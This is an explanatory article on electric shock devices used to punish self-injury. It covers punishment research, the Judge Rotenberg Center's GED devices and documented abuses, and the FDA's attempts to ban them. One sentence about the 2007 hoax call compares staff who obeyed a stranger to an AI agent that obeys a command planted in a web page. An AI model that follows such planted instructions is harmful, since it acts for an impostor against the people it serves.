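Nathan Azrin and William Holz gave the classic account of effective punishment in 1966, drawing largely on animal experiments. Punishment works best when it comes immediately, follows every response and is strong from the start, and when the animal has another way to earn the same reward. In 2002, Dorothea Lerman and Christina Vorndran reviewed what this research meant for treatment. They concluded that clinicians still needed to know much more, including how to withdraw punishment successfully.

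An automatic device is good at delivering shocks immediately and consistently. Lerman (2023), in *When Science Cannot Guide us*, says research overwhelmingly indicates that punishment works less well when it is delayed or occasional. Occasional rewards can make a behavior persist, but an occasional shock may barely discourage it. A late shock may also punish whatever the person has done in the meantime, such as picking up a toy.

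The effect of delay may be smaller for people who can work out the rule. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* describes an experiment in which 167 people clicked on two planets to earn points, and clicking on one of the planets could also lead to punishment. Changing the delay between the click and the cue that followed it did not significantly change how well they avoided the punished planet. But the participants were 17 to 32 years old and playing a computer game, so the result is weak evidence about how delay would affect a child with a severe intellectual disability.

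Clinicians who start with a weak shock and increase it only if necessary, which seems humane, could end up using more pain than those who start with a stronger one. Animals that first receive a weak shock can adapt, and then carry on through a shock that would have stopped them at the outset. SIBIS had a low maximum intensity, which prevented escalation within the device but not a switch to a stronger device. The Rotenberg Center reported that SIBIS did not work for most of its clients, and it went on to build the GED.

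A stronger shock may also be the wrong remedy. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that rats that kept making a punished response had not learned that the response led to the shock. They were not indifferent to pain, and the reward did not outweigh it. If the same is true of some people who injure themselves, a stronger shock would hurt them more without teaching them what to avoid.

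*Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, a 2018 review, explains that a shock becomes less unpleasant if a reward reliably follows it. For example, if a nurse hurries over to comfort a patient each time the buzzer sounds, and the patient wants company, the shock could become a sign that company is coming.

### Side effects

The engineers and the clinicians described the device differently. Newman wrote that its circuit was powerful enough to cause "a painful shock", while Linscheid and colleagues called the stimulation mild. The pain is intended, since an aversive stimulus that nobody minded would not work, and the dispute is about the shocks' other effects.

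Behavior analysts have long warned that punishment can cause fear, aggression and attempts to escape from the device or the person in charge of it. Studies of contingent shock offer some support for this. Duker and Seys reported panic, extreme anxiety and "freezing", in which a person stops doing almost anything. Perone and colleagues point out that these effects were temporary and subsided by the second session for five participants.

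Researchers who measured side effects got surprisingly good results. Linscheid, Pejeau and colleagues (1994) treated one person's head hitting with SIBIS and recorded a better mood and more interest in the surroundings, gains that were still present a year later. Perone and colleagues found that across four such papers, smiling and other positive signs increased or stayed the same during treatment, while crying and other negative signs decreased or stayed the same. They also found an error in a 2020 review by Zarcone and colleagues, which professional bodies had cited in calling for a ban. Zarcone and colleagues wrote that two studies had reported crying and negative vocalizations in response to shock, but both studies had reported a decrease in them.

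However, these four papers measured side effects in only five people. If a harm affected one wearer in five, a random group of five would include no one affected about a third of the time. These five were also not a random group, because they came from published successes. Someone who has just stopped hitting themselves in the head may smile more for that reason, even if the shocks also caused harm. Most of the measurements also concern visible behavior, so they could miss problems such as nightmares in someone who cannot speak.

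FDA's *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020), the rule with which the agency tried to ban such devices, lists many more risks, including burns, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and learned helplessness, in which a person stops trying to respond. The FDA believes that published studies underreport harm, so it also drew on experts, state agencies and former residents of the Rotenberg Center. It says it accepts weaker evidence for a risk than for a benefit. A single report of a patient who injured himself more after a shock may be enough to identify a risk, but a single report of improvement can't establish that a device works.

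This is a reasonable way to protect patients, but the FDA's list of possible harms doesn't show how often they occur. The wider research on punishment gives some reason to think that severe reactions are less common than critics have feared. A 1983 review quoted by Perone and colleagues found that most side effects lasted minutes or days and that the worst occurred when therapists taught too few other skills. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* cites more recent work with similar findings. There is thus fairly good evidence that shock causes fear and distress at the time, while lasting psychological injury from a device like SIBIS is plausible but poorly measured.

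Adaptation is easier to document. The shock lost its effect on the person whose improvement faded after 32 months and on the one for whom 40 milliamps stopped working after six months, although the reports do not prove that either had simply become used to it.

Punishment also has a side effect on the person who delivers it. If a carer shocks a patient who is screaming and bleeding from self-injury, and the self-injury stops, the carer's relief reinforces the use of shock. Sidman, whose rats pressed levers to postpone shocks, warned that "coercive therapy produces coercive therapists". Perone and colleagues take this danger seriously, but they cite a textbook for it rather than a measurement of how carers' behavior changes. An automatic device delivers each shock without the carer, but someone still has to strap it on in the morning and decide whether to keep using it. A day with little self-injury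 reinforces those decisions too, and makes it less urgent to look for another treatment.

### Functional analysis and the alternatives

Two children may hit their heads in the same way for different reasons. One does it because an adult comes running, the other because the teacher takes away a difficult task. SIBIS would give both the same shock, but the first child would still be lonely and the second would still have to do the task.

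Functional analysis is a method for finding out what reinforces a particular person's behavior. Brian Iwata, who also worked on the 1990 study of SIBIS, developed it with colleagues in the early 1980s. In short sessions, clinicians arrange different consequences for self-injury and compare how often it occurs:

- In the attention condition, an adult responds to the person only after self-injury.
- In the demand condition, the adult presents tasks and stops for a while after self-injury.
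- In the alone condition, the person has no company and little to do.
- In the play condition, the person gets attention freely and faces no demands. This serves as the comparison.

If the self-injury is frequent only in the demand condition, it probably works as an escape from demands. If it continues when the person is alone, its own effects may reinforce it, for example by producing a sensation or dulling pain. Behavior analysts call this automatic reinforcement. Iwata and colleagues (1994) brought together 152 of these analyses in *The functions of self-injurious behavior* and found that escape was the most common function. The method briefly rewards the behavior that clinicians want to stop. When that is too dangerous, they can test a milder behavior that tends to come first, or end the session at the first self-injury and measure how long it took to occur.

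Clinicians can use the result to decide what to offer instead. In a 1985 experiment, Carr and Durand taught four children with severe behavior problems to ask for attention or for help. A child who acted up when work was hard improved after learning to ask for help but not after learning to ask for attention, even though adults answered both requests. Clinicians usually combine this approach, called functional communication training, with extinction, so that the child gets a break by asking for one but not by hitting. They may also give attention on a timer, so that the child has less reason to hit for it.

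The results of this approach seem to have improved. Perone and colleagues report three studies that counted how often problem behavior fell by at least 90 percent:

- In a 1998 study, communication training with extinction reached that mark in 44 percent of cases. Adding punishment, which here did not mean skin shock, brought it to 100 percent.
- In a 2013 study, training combined with other reinforcement reached it in 71 percent of cases. Adding punishment worked in 55 percent of the remainder.
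- In a 2016 study, only one of 25 applications needed punishment.

Critics of shock often cite the last of these. In *Contingent Electric Skin Shock*, a defense of the treatment by staff of the Rotenberg Center, Blenkush, O'Neill and O'Neill (2023) object that the patients in the cited work were outpatients with an average age of 7.7. They contrast these patients with a recent client of theirs, a man in his twenties who weighed over 250 pounds and needed six to eight staff to restrain him. The objection is fair, because success with a second-grader who lives at home does not show that the same method would work for this man. The studies also concentrated on behavior with a social function. When behavior is automatically reinforced, there may be no adult who can withhold the reward.

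Even so, this gap is as much a reason for better treatment research as for shock. Hagopian and colleagues have divided automatically reinforced self-injury into subtypes, at least one of which responds poorly to reinforcement. *Application of the augmented competing stimulus assessment* (2025) describes a search for objects that could replace self-restraint in five inpatients with a treatment-resistant subtype. *Molecular Pathways, Neural Circuits and Emerging Therapies for Self-Injurious Behaviour* (2025) calls behavioral treatment the cornerstone of care but says that severe cases still lack good options.

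### How each side reads the studies

The FDA accepts that shock can interrupt self-injury immediately, but says no one has established a durable conditioning effect. It notes that there are no randomized trials, that the studies are very small and often decades old, and that patients usually received other treatments at the same time. The agency gives more weight to the research on positive behavior support, which changes a person's surroundings and teaches skills, partly because a single analysis of it combined 423 case reports.

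Perone and colleagues read much the same studies as the FDA and concluded that shock can be effective, in rare cases, as part of a program built on reinforcement. The two disagree less about the facts than they seem to, because they define success differently. The task force counts treatment as successful if self-injury stays low while the person wears the device. The FDA looks for evidence that the person has learned not to self-injure, and for a benefit large enough to justify the risks when other treatments exist. Someone who rarely self-injures during five years on the device but relapses whenever it comes off would meet only the task force's standard.

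The first standard has some merit, since people don't consider insulin a failure just because patients have to keep taking it. But shock, unlike insulin, works by hurting people. The need for permanent treatment also makes every uncertainty about shock more serious, because a side effect that is tolerable for a month may not be tolerable for twenty years. It also changes what a parent or guardian is agreeing to, and the task force wanted anyone giving consent to be told that the shocks might never end.

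Defenders of shock argue that the treatment patients would actually get instead is often worse. Blenkush and colleagues describe "Ms. A", who went through 5,354 restraints, 20 psychiatric drugs and 329 variations of behavioral treatment before shock ended her destructive behavior in 2019. If the record is accurate, such a sudden change is hard to attribute to chance. But we can't tell from one case how often this happens, or whether the best current treatment from another team would have worked for her. The nine treatment providers the task force interviewed all managed without shock and reported success with most clients, but they relied heavily on medication, took few of the most severe cases and had long waiting lists.

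*Additional Comments on the Use of Contingent Electric Skin Shock* (2023) argues that the literature does not show shock to be more effective than less intrusive treatments, and that using those treatments does not lead to overreliance on restraint. Blenkush and colleagues reply that the studies usually cited against shock never compared it directly with the alternatives. Both points can be true, because a missing comparison supports neither side, but it leaves those who want to use a painful treatment without the evidence they need.

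ABAI's members voted to oppose shock under any condition, against the advice of the task force. Lerman, who had helped write that advice, voted with the majority. She had come to think that clinicians were using shock in ways controlled studies had never tested, with stronger currents, longer delays and milder target behaviors. She also opposes further research on it, preferring to put the effort into painless treatments. The FDA's rule would still allow clinical studies under a special exemption, but a trial would need willing researchers. By 2022, the only people presenting new data on the treatment at behavior analysis conferences were affiliated with the Rotenberg Center.

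## The graduated electronic decelerator at the Judge Rotenberg Center

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential school for children and adults in Canton, Massachusetts, is the only institution in the United States known to still use contingent shock for self-injury and aggression. The psychologist Matthew Israel founded it in 1971. Its staff at first punished residents with spanking, pinching and muscle squeezes. Israel later turned to electric shock, saying that it was more consistent and that the older methods were causing injuries.

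About half of the center's 234 residents, some only nine or ten years old, wore shock devices in 2007, according to Mother Jones' *Rotenberg Center Blasted Gov Eliot Spitzer and Media* (2007). The number has since fallen. Crookes, the center's executive director, reported 60 of 241 residents in *Aversive Conditioning Devices* (2014), a presentation to an FDA advisory panel. In RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*, an FDA official estimates that around 50 people had a treatment plan that allowed shock.

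### From SIBIS to the GED-4

The center started with SIBIS. Israel reported that one student received more than 5,000 SIBIS shocks in a day without the change in behavior he wanted. At 0.2 seconds each, the shocks would total nearly 17 minutes. The manufacturer refused to build a stronger version, so Israel designed his own device, the graduated electronic decelerator (GED).

FDA's *Banned Devices; Proposal to Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2016) gives these outputs, in milliamps (mA):

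| Device | Average current | Peak current | Length of each shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIBIS | 3.5 mA | 10 mA | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds |
| GED and GED-3A | 12 mA | 29.4 mA | 2 seconds |
| GED-4 | 42 mA | 90 mA | 2 seconds |

People often describe the first GED as a 30-milliamp device and the GED-4 as a 90-milliamp one. The FDA's figures support those numbers as peak currents. Crookes gives 15 mA for the GED-3A and 41 mA for the GED-4. Most of the gap comes from how people measure the current. The GED sends 80 pulses a second, each lasting 3.125 milliseconds, so current flows a quarter of the time. If the pulses are rectangular, their root mean square, an average that reflects the current's power to heat, is the peak times the square root of one quarter, or half the peak. 30 mA and 15 mA can therefore describe the same shock.

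The comparison with SIBIS is rougher, because the FDA's averages assume a higher skin resistance for SIBIS than for the GED. Even so, a GED-4 shock has about nine times the peak current of a SIBIS shock and lasts at least ten times as long. The difference in pain is harder to estimate, because pain thresholds ranged from 3.9 to 11.6 mA in a study the FDA cites, and sweat or an earlier shock at the same spot can make a shock feel worse.

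An FDA inspection report (2000) dates the first use of the GED-4 to 1992, two years before the agency cleared the original GED. Israel said he built stronger devices because some students had adapted to the first one. The FDA warns that when shock does not work on someone, this approach can lead to ever stronger shocks "with the same result".

In *JRC Responses to Allegations in NYSED June 9, 2006 Report* (2006), the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center says that clinicians chose the stronger GED-4 first for certain students, as the "most effective, least intrusive treatment". There is a reasonable argument for this, because starting with weak shocks can lead to adaptation. But clinicians who start with the GED-4 never find out whether the weaker device would have been enough. In 2006, courts had approved the GED-4 for 24 students from New York, but the center was using it on only ten. It said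 that the ordinary GED worked well enough for the other 14, whose approvals apparently came before anyone knew whether they would need the stronger shock.

### How the center gave the shocks

Residents carried the device in a fanny pack or knapsack, with electrodes on their arms, legs or stomach. Most wore it day and night. A staff member watched for the target behaviors and pressed a button on a transmitter to give a shock.

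Much of what outsiders know about this routine comes from the New York State Education Department, which sent reviewers in April and May 2006, when nearly 150 school-age New Yorkers lived at the center. *Observations and Findings of Out-of-State Program Visitation* (Kindlon, Bandini and colleagues, 2006) cites the center's director of clinical services as saying that a shock usually came 15 to 30 seconds after the behavior. SIBIS gave its shock at once, but the delay at the center meant that a resident who swore and then sat down quietly could receive the shock while sitting quietly.

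The center had more formal safeguards than any AI shock tool. Massachusetts tried to close it in the 1980s and again in the 1990s. The New York State Education Department explains that the resulting settlement allowed painful treatment only after a court hearing for each student. In this procedure, called substituted judgment, a judge tries to decide what the person would choose if they were competent to make the decision. Crookes lists further requirements:

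- Other treatments have failed, and a parent or guardian consents in writing.
- A psychologist or behavior analyst with a doctorate writes the plan.
- A physician, a peer review committee, a human rights committee and the school district or agency that referred the person all approve it.
- The person has a court-appointed lawyer, who may hire experts to oppose the treatment, and the court reviews the plan every year.

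Two staff members were also supposed to verify the behavior before a shock, but the center waived this check for residents who had their own staff member, and its 2006 reply called the check "not a required procedure". Kindlon and colleagues saw a new staff member take over one such student after a brief spoken instruction. The departing colleague added on the way out that the student was deaf. The center says the exchange was a routine reminder to a trained employee, not the employee's training.

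Cameras recorded the residents and staff around the clock. Four to six people per shift watched about 240 residents, mainly to check that staff were carrying out the written programs. This made it harder for staff to shock someone on a whim or to withhold a prescribed shock out of mercy. Greg Miller, a former teacher's assistant, said staff feared losing their jobs if they failed to give one.

The center had to report to the court's monitor when someone received more than 50 shocks in 24 hours or 250 in a week. Staff could exceed these thresholds, and the monitor learned of heavy use only after the fact.

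### Seats and holsters that gave shocks automatically

The center also had devices that delivered shocks automatically. Kindlon and colleagues describe a seat cushion that shocked a student for standing up and a waist holster that shocked a student for pulling out a hand. The shocks repeated at regular intervals, such as every three seconds, until the student sat down or put the hand back.

The center called this "automatic negative reinforcement", which is accurate but incomplete, because the shocks also punished standing up. SIBIS responded to a blow to the head, which is dangerous in itself, whereas the cushion responded to a student leaving a chair and could not detect why the student had stood up. The reviewers pointed out that a student who got up and fell would keep receiving shocks.

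At one shock every three seconds, a student would reach the court's reporting threshold of 50 shocks in two and a half minutes. The center objected that staff switched the devices on and off by remote control and that there was a backup switch. Because the student had no switch, these controls would help a student who fell only if an employee was paying attention.

### What the center punished

The people in the main SIBIS study had all hit their own heads or faces, but the center treated a much wider group. Kindlon and colleagues found 71 New York students whose education plans included Level III interventions, a Massachusetts category that covers skin shock, restraint and the withholding of food. Of these, 33 were classified as having an "emotional disturbance" and 21 had autism. Many of the New York students at the center had low-average to average intelligence, and some had histories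 of abuse.

Students' records prescribed Level III interventions for a wide range of behaviors, from aggression and self-injury to nagging, interrupting, slouching, whispering, "failure to maintain a neat appearance" and stopping work for more than ten seconds. Not all of these behaviors necessarily led to a shock. The center said that it punished untidiness only by taking away points or tokens, but it did defend shocks for some minor behaviors. One student received 18 shocks in April 2005, ten for major aggression or destruction and eight for inappropriate remarks and interfering with education.

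The center defended punishing minor behaviors by arguing that they can lead to dangerous ones. If a student always swears before attacking someone, it reasoned, staff can prevent the attack by punishing the swearing. It used the same reasoning to justify punishing attempts, the beginning of an act, and the milder versions that remain as the behavior fades. It said one student's nagging was a compulsion that often came before attempts to obtain and swallow dangerous substances.

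In particular students, a behavior such as swearing could be a warning sign of an outburst. But almost anything a person does before an outburst can be called a warning sign, and punishing the behavior removes the evidence of whether it was one. If the student stops swearing and doesn't attack anyone, staff can't tell whether they prevented an attack or punished harmless swearing. Kindlon and colleagues noted that clinicians ordinarily use such signs as a cue to step in and calm things down, which doesn't require the clinicians to be right every time.

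A longer list also made it harder to get off the device. The center's policy was to start withdrawing the GED only after a year with no major problem behaviors, and its director of clinical services told the reviewers that this meant none in any category. A student who had stopped hitting people could therefore stay on the device for being disruptive or disobedient. For at least one student, the device seems to have caused the behavior it was meant to treat, since the teacher's notes recorded aggression only in anticipation of a shock.

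The number of shocks per offense grew as well. Four New York students had approval for several shocks after a single act, such as five for one act of aggression. One student's plan called for strapping the student to a board and giving five shocks over ten minutes for pulling a fire alarm. In a "behavior rehearsal lesson", staff provoked a rare but dangerous behavior in order to punish it. Staff told the reviewers about a session in which someone thrust a pen or pencil toward a student's mouth, shouting "You want to eat this?" The student would get five shocks for moving toward the object and one for turning away. Nine New York students had approval for these lessons, but the center said it had not used them on any of the nine.

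New York soon restricted the practice through emergency rules. The center said that under those rules it was using the GED on the state's school-age students only for aggression and self-abuse. An outside rule could therefore shorten the list of behaviors punished with shocks when the center's own committees had not.

### Accidental and repeated shocks

Some shocks followed no target behavior. Staff sometimes pressed the wrong button, and devices sometimes malfunctioned and kept giving shocks until someone removed them. The FDA had identified errant shocks as a risk of such devices as early as 1978.

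The center guarded against staff mistakes with the two-person check and a policy of dismissing anyone responsible for a confirmed misapplication. But a second employee can confirm only that a shock is deserved, which doesn't prevent a device from firing by itself or a slip of the thumb after both employees have agreed. Automatic dismissal may also discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes.

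The center relied on testing and repair to guard against faulty devices. The FDA inspected the center in 2000 after a complaint that it returned malfunctioning devices to use without proper tests. The inspector did not confirm the complaint, but did find incomplete investigations of failures, missing device histories and no schedule for calibrating equipment that needed it every 90 days. With such records, the center would have struggled to tell whether a device that misfired had done so before.

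Kindlon and colleagues describe a policy under which staff sometimes gave students unfair or mistaken shocks on purpose, to teach them to accept unfairness without "pleading". Students who appealed to a psychologist faced consequences. A student who was shocked by accident therefore couldn't know it was an accident and had good reason to keep quiet, even though a student's protest should have been the simplest warning of such an error.

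Crookes told the FDA's panel that the error rate was below 0.01 percent, or fewer than one shock in 10,000, but did not say how many shocks the center had given or over what period. The hoax call of 2007 alone led to 106 unwarranted shocks. If the rate includes them, the center must have given more than a million shocks.

### Andre McCollins

In 2002, staff strapped Andre McCollins, an autistic student from New York City, to a board and shocked him 31 times over seven hours. The shocks began when he refused to take off his coat. Unsilenced's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center*, a page in a campaigners' archive, says that he spent more than a month in the hospital afterward and that his mother sued. The center's video of that day, which the public first saw in 2012, shows him screaming and begging for the shocks to stop.

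According to accounts of the case, most of the later shocks were for screaming and tensing his muscles, both of which people do when they are in pain. If a plan lists screaming as a target behavior, a shock that makes someone scream leads to another shock, and this can continue until the person is too exhausted to react or a human decides to stop it.

The main safeguard was the court-approved treatment plan. It limited which behaviors staff could punish, but it evidently did not make them stop when the punishment was producing more of those behaviors. Miller said staff had to apply such plans literally, so that "a scream was a scream". People watched the staff on camera, but their job was to check that staff followed the program. The court's monitor might not have heard about the 31 shocks in one day either, because that number is well below the reporting threshold that New York's reviewers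 found in 2006.

A rule that paused the shocks when the behavior increased, or a doctor or nurse with the authority to end the session, might have stopped them within minutes. An automatic device could apply the rule more reliably than frightened employees, but only if someone had programmed it to.

### The hoax call

On August 26, 2007, a former student called one of the center's group homes, posing as a supervisor. Fox News' *Officials investigating prank call that led to shock treatments at special needs* reports that the caller claimed to be from the founder's office. The caller ordered punishments for two residents, aged 16 and 19, for misbehaving earlier that evening. Staff woke them and gave one 77 shocks and the other 29, according to ABC News' *Electric Shocks Can Continue at Mass. School After Hoax*. The New York Times' *Parents Defend School's Use of Shock Therapy* (2007), citing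 the state's investigation, reports that the 77 shocks took three hours.

None of the staff had seen the two misbehave. Other residents said the two had done nothing wrong, and one suggested the call was a hoax. The center reported the incident to the state the next day and fired seven employees, including one who had been on duty watching the cameras.

As a safeguard, staff at the center normally had to see a behavior before punishing it, but the center had already allowed an exception. A year earlier, Kindlon and colleagues had described how an employee reviewing video could report a missed offense to a psychologist, who could then order a shock long after the event. One student told them that staff had woken her, made her stand up, shocked her across the stomach and only then explained that it was for something she had done earlier in the day. An order to wake two residents and punish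 them for an earlier offense would therefore have sounded plausible.

The two-person check also failed, because a second employee could not verify a behavior that nobody in the house had seen. The device did not cap the number of shocks.

The staff followed a stranger's instruction because it resembled the ones they usually received, much as an AI agent does when it obeys a command planted in a web page. They could have caught the hoax by calling the supervisor on a known number. A hard limit on the number of shocks would have reduced the harm even though they believed the caller.

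### The case for the center

Israel said in the Village Voice's *School of Shock* that the students who received shocks "can't be served anywhere else". For some of them this was close to the truth. In 2005, by the center's account, a New York education official asked it to take a nine-year-old with a heart condition whose self-injury was threatening his life. No program in New York would accept him. The center says that adding shock to its reward program ended his self-injury and that he came off his medication.

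Crookes describes two more such residents. Samantha slapped her head thousands of times a day and detached her retinas. After treatment with the GED, she hurt herself much less and could have surgery to repair the damage. Staff had to restrain Andrew 1,945 times between 2007 and 2011, for 748 hours in total. With the GED, his aggression stopped, his self-injury nearly disappeared, and he began going on weekly outings with his family. On average, the center's shock patients had been expelled from or refused by 12 to 15 other placements.

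Many families agree that the center helped. One parent, Ms. Handon, told the New York Times, "Now I think I can bring her home." The FDA reports that when it proposed its ban, one parents' group sent 32 letters from residents' relatives opposing the ban, and three former residents also wrote to oppose it. A parent whose daughter is blinding herself may reasonably prefer two seconds of pain to the loss of her sight, so it would be wrong to dismiss these families as cruel or naive.

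By 2014, the center was also describing much more restrained use of shock than New York's reviewers had found. Residents spent about 12 months in other treatment before their first shock. Those on the GED averaged fewer than two shocks a week, and six had received none in six months. These figures are encouraging, but as with Sidman's rats, the threat of shock may have controlled far more behavior than the number of shocks suggests.

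The claim that all other treatments had failed also depends on how well the center tried them. In 2006, its website said it had "little use" for functional analysis, although the center told New York that it analyzed behavior continuously. One student's recorded problem behaviors rose from 800 a week on arrival to an average of 12,000. The center suggested that the increase came when staff began making demands, after a first week without any. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to change the demands. The reviewers found that the center used the rising numbers to justify shock instead of looking for alternatives.

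Severe cases like Samantha's are the strongest argument for having the GED available, but they do not justify using it on someone for swearing. Severe cases alone are therefore not an adequate defense of a program that used the device for both.

### Consent by proxy

Residents usually did not consent to the shocks themselves. Their parents or guardians signed, and a judge decided on their behalf. The FDA does not dispute that this consent was legally valid, but it objects that consent does nothing to reduce the risk, because someone who finds the shocks unbearable, or lives in fear of the next one, cannot opt out. A smoker can take off a shock wristband, but a resident of the center who tried to remove the device could be strapped to a platform and given more shocks.

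Parents were not entirely free to refuse either. Kindlon and colleagues report that the center sent marketing representatives to families' homes with gifts and told parents that agreeing to painful treatment might be a condition of enrollment. The center replied that it required this agreement in advance for fewer than a quarter of new admissions, and that it stopped the shocks whenever a parent withdrew consent. If it could not then keep the child safe, it said, it asked for a meeting to find another placement. The prospect of such a meeting must have strongly discouraged objections from a family that a dozen programs had turned away.

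A proxy also needs to know what the person is going through, and the center made that difficult. One young woman told New York's reviewers that she thought about killing herself every day and had no one to talk to about it, because she was not allowed to start a conversation with staff. Another wept and asked the reviewers to take her back to New York. A former resident wrote that after an unexplained shock in bed, "I really stopped sleeping", and her insomnia lasted after she came off the device. The center told New York that the GED had no negative side effects to consider.

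These accounts do not show how most residents felt, and the former residents who opposed the ban evidently felt differently. But the accounts describe so much fear that it is hard to be confident that residents who cannot speak were not also afraid.

Disability Rights International, an advocacy group, argued that the practice was torture. It reported that some students had received dozens or hundreds of shocks in a day, and quoted a psychologist who had visited the center on behalf of New York: "You could not do this to a convicted felon." According to Unsilenced, the United Nations special rapporteur on torture, an independent expert, concluded in 2013 that using the GED violated the UN Convention against Torture. That conclusion does not bind American courts.

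The convention defines torture as severe pain or suffering that someone inflicts intentionally, for a purpose such as punishment or coercion, with the involvement or acquiescence of a public official. Public money paid for the placements and courts approved the shocks, so the dispute is mainly about severity and purpose. The center calls the shocks treatment, and behavior analysts use "punishment" without implying blame. That defense has some force when a shock interrupts a woman who is detaching her own retinas, but very little when staff wake a teenager to shock her for something she did hours earlier, which is punishment in the ordinary sense.

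## The FDA's attempts to ban shock devices for behavior

The FDA cleared the GED for sale in 1994 and in 2014 first asked outside experts about banning it. It issued a ban in 2020, but a court struck it down the next year. Congress then changed the law so that the agency could try again, and in early December 2026 the second ban was still a proposal.

### Clearance and a mistaken exemption

In 1979, the FDA put aversive conditioning devices in class II, its middle risk class. The agency knew the devices could worsen a patient's psychological condition or deliver a dangerous current, but the FDA and its advisers believed performance standards would make the devices safe enough. The FDA received no public comments on the plan.

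A company could then sell a new device by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, which usually doesn't require a clinical trial. The FDA cleared four products for treating self-injury on this basis, according to its *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2016): the Whistle Stop in 1976, SIBIS in 1986, a remote trigger for SIBIS in 1987 and the GED on December 5, 1994.

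The FDA did not require equivalent devices to be equally strong. Its reviewers looked at the average current and the power per square centimeter of skin, which help predict burns and other physical injuries. By the agency's figures, the GED delivered about six times as much power per square centimeter as SIBIS. Neither measure predicts fear or suffering well, which the FDA now considers only loosely related to the strength of a shock.

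The center used two later models that the FDA has never cleared, the GED-3A and the much stronger GED-4. In 2000, the agency wrongly told the center that it didn't need clearance, citing an exemption meant for licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice. It corrected the mistake in a letter in May 2011 and sent a formal warning in December 2012. The mistake helps explain why the stronger devices stayed in use for so long, but not how they came into use, because the center started using the GED-4 in 1992.

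The FDA could perhaps have acted against these two models simply because they lacked clearance, but a ban would also stop the center from returning to the original GED.

### From the expert panel to the 2020 rule

On April 24, 2014, the FDA convened 18 panelists from fields including psychology, neurology, bioethics and statistics. MedPage Today reported that the agency asked them to discuss questions but not to vote. Most of them concluded that the devices posed a substantial and unreasonable risk, according to *FDA panel recommends banning “aversive” shock devices* (McCarthy, 2014). TASH, a disability organization, notes that most also thought a ban would have to cover devices already in use. Otherwise the center, which makes its own devices, could have kept using the ones it had.

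The panelists also felt that a clinical study of the device would be unethical. Defenders of shock can fairly complain that the FDA criticizes their evidence for lacking randomized trials when its own advisers would not want anyone to run one. But if experts consider a treatment too harmful to test in a supervised study, it is hard to justify giving it routinely to people who cannot refuse it.

The FDA proposed a ban in April 2016 and received more than 1,500 comments, most of them in favor. It issued the final rule on March 6, 2020, giving the center 30 days to comply, or 180 days for residents whose doctors were supervising their move to other treatment. The agency had banned only two other devices since it gained the power to do so in 1976.

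### How the agency applied the legal test

The FDA can ban a device that presents "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury" if better labeling cannot correct the problem. A risk is substantial if it is important relative to the benefit of keeping the device on the market. The agency decides whether the risk is unreasonable by comparing the device with the treatments doctors currently use. It doesn't have to prove that the device has injured anyone.

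A dangerous device can therefore stay on the market if it does enough good and nothing safer would work. For example, the FDA has no plans to ban implanted defibrillators, even though they give patients a frightening shock to the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous.

The FDA used evidence from patients with defibrillators to assess the GED. Like the center's residents, these patients receive repeated shocks they cannot control, and some develop post-traumatic stress disorder. But they also live with a heart condition that could kill them, and the FDA cites a 2011 report that could not establish whether the shocks or the condition caused the disorder. It also cites researchers who consider shock the main difference between these patients and other heart patients, which supports the comparison but does not prove that the shocks caused the disorder. By 2020, the FDA acknowledged that the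 evidence for some risks was weaker than it had claimed in 2016, although new information had strengthened the evidence for others.

The FDA found no good evidence that the shocks had a lasting effect. It concluded that interrupting self-injury temporarily did not justify the risks, because other clinicians were treating similar patients without shock.

The center disputed that the patients were similar. The FDA estimated that at least 330,000 Americans injured themselves or were aggressive, about 25,000 of them severely. The center was using shock on about 51 people in 2016 and argued that nobody else could treat them. The FDA replied that it had no evidence the center received the most extreme cases.

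The 51 people are only 0.2 percent of 25,000, and a group that small might really respond to nothing else, so the numbers don't settle this argument. But in 2014, nearly three-quarters of the people on the GED came from Massachusetts and New York, which together have about 8 percent of the country's population. If severity alone determined who needed shock, patients would come from all over the country. Many people probably ended up on the device partly because of where they lived and which placements their state would pay for.

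The FDA also concluded that a new label would not solve the problem. The GED's label already limited it to patients for whom other treatments had failed, but the agency doubted that the center had really tried the alternatives. A label is also written for the person holding the transmitter, and does not help a resident who wants the shocks to stop.

### The 2021 ruling

The center and a group of parents and guardians challenged the rule in court. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for them two to one in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). It held that the agency could not ban a device for one use while allowing it for others. It did not decide whether the FDA was right about the harms and benefits of shock.

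The case turned on a law from 1997 that protects off-label use, in which a doctor uses a device for a condition other than the one it was cleared for. Under this law, the FDA may not "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's authority to use "any legally marketed device" for any condition. Judge David Sentelle's argument for the majority went roughly as follows:

1. The FDA's rule left shock devices legal for other purposes, such as quitting smoking.
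2. The devices were therefore still legally marketed.
3. Practitioners may use a legally marketed device for any condition, including self-injury.
4. By banning that use, the FDA was unlawfully interfering with the practice of medicine.

The FDA objected that it would be strange if it could ban a device completely but not for its most dangerous use. Sentelle answered that a greater power does not always include a lesser one. The US attorney general, for instance, may ban certain drugs outright but may not prohibit specific uses that states accept as legitimate medicine. Sentelle added that states have traditionally regulated medicine, so the court would need an explicit statement from Congress before letting the FDA step in.

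Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan disagreed with the second step. He argued that a device can be legally marketed for one purpose and not for another, and that the FDA already regulates devices this way. Companies can sell cranial electrotherapy stimulators for insomnia or anxiety under class II rules, but need a much more demanding approval to sell them for depression. If the FDA banned shock devices for self-injury, they would no longer be legally marketed for that purpose, so the 1997 law would not protect their use for it. Doctors could still use devices off-label for anything the agency had not banned.

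Srinivasan accepted that the majority's reading was possible, but he thought the FDA's was too and that the court should defer to the agency. His practical argument was stronger than the majority's. Under the majority's reading, the FDA could have made its ban lawful by also banning shock devices for smokers who wanted them, which would have interfered with doctors even more.

In September 2021, the government asked the full court to rehear the case. The FDA's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc for the Federal Respondents* (2021) argued that the rule did not stop physicians from using legally marketed devices off-label. The petition failed, and the agency needed help from Congress.

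### The new law and the second proposal

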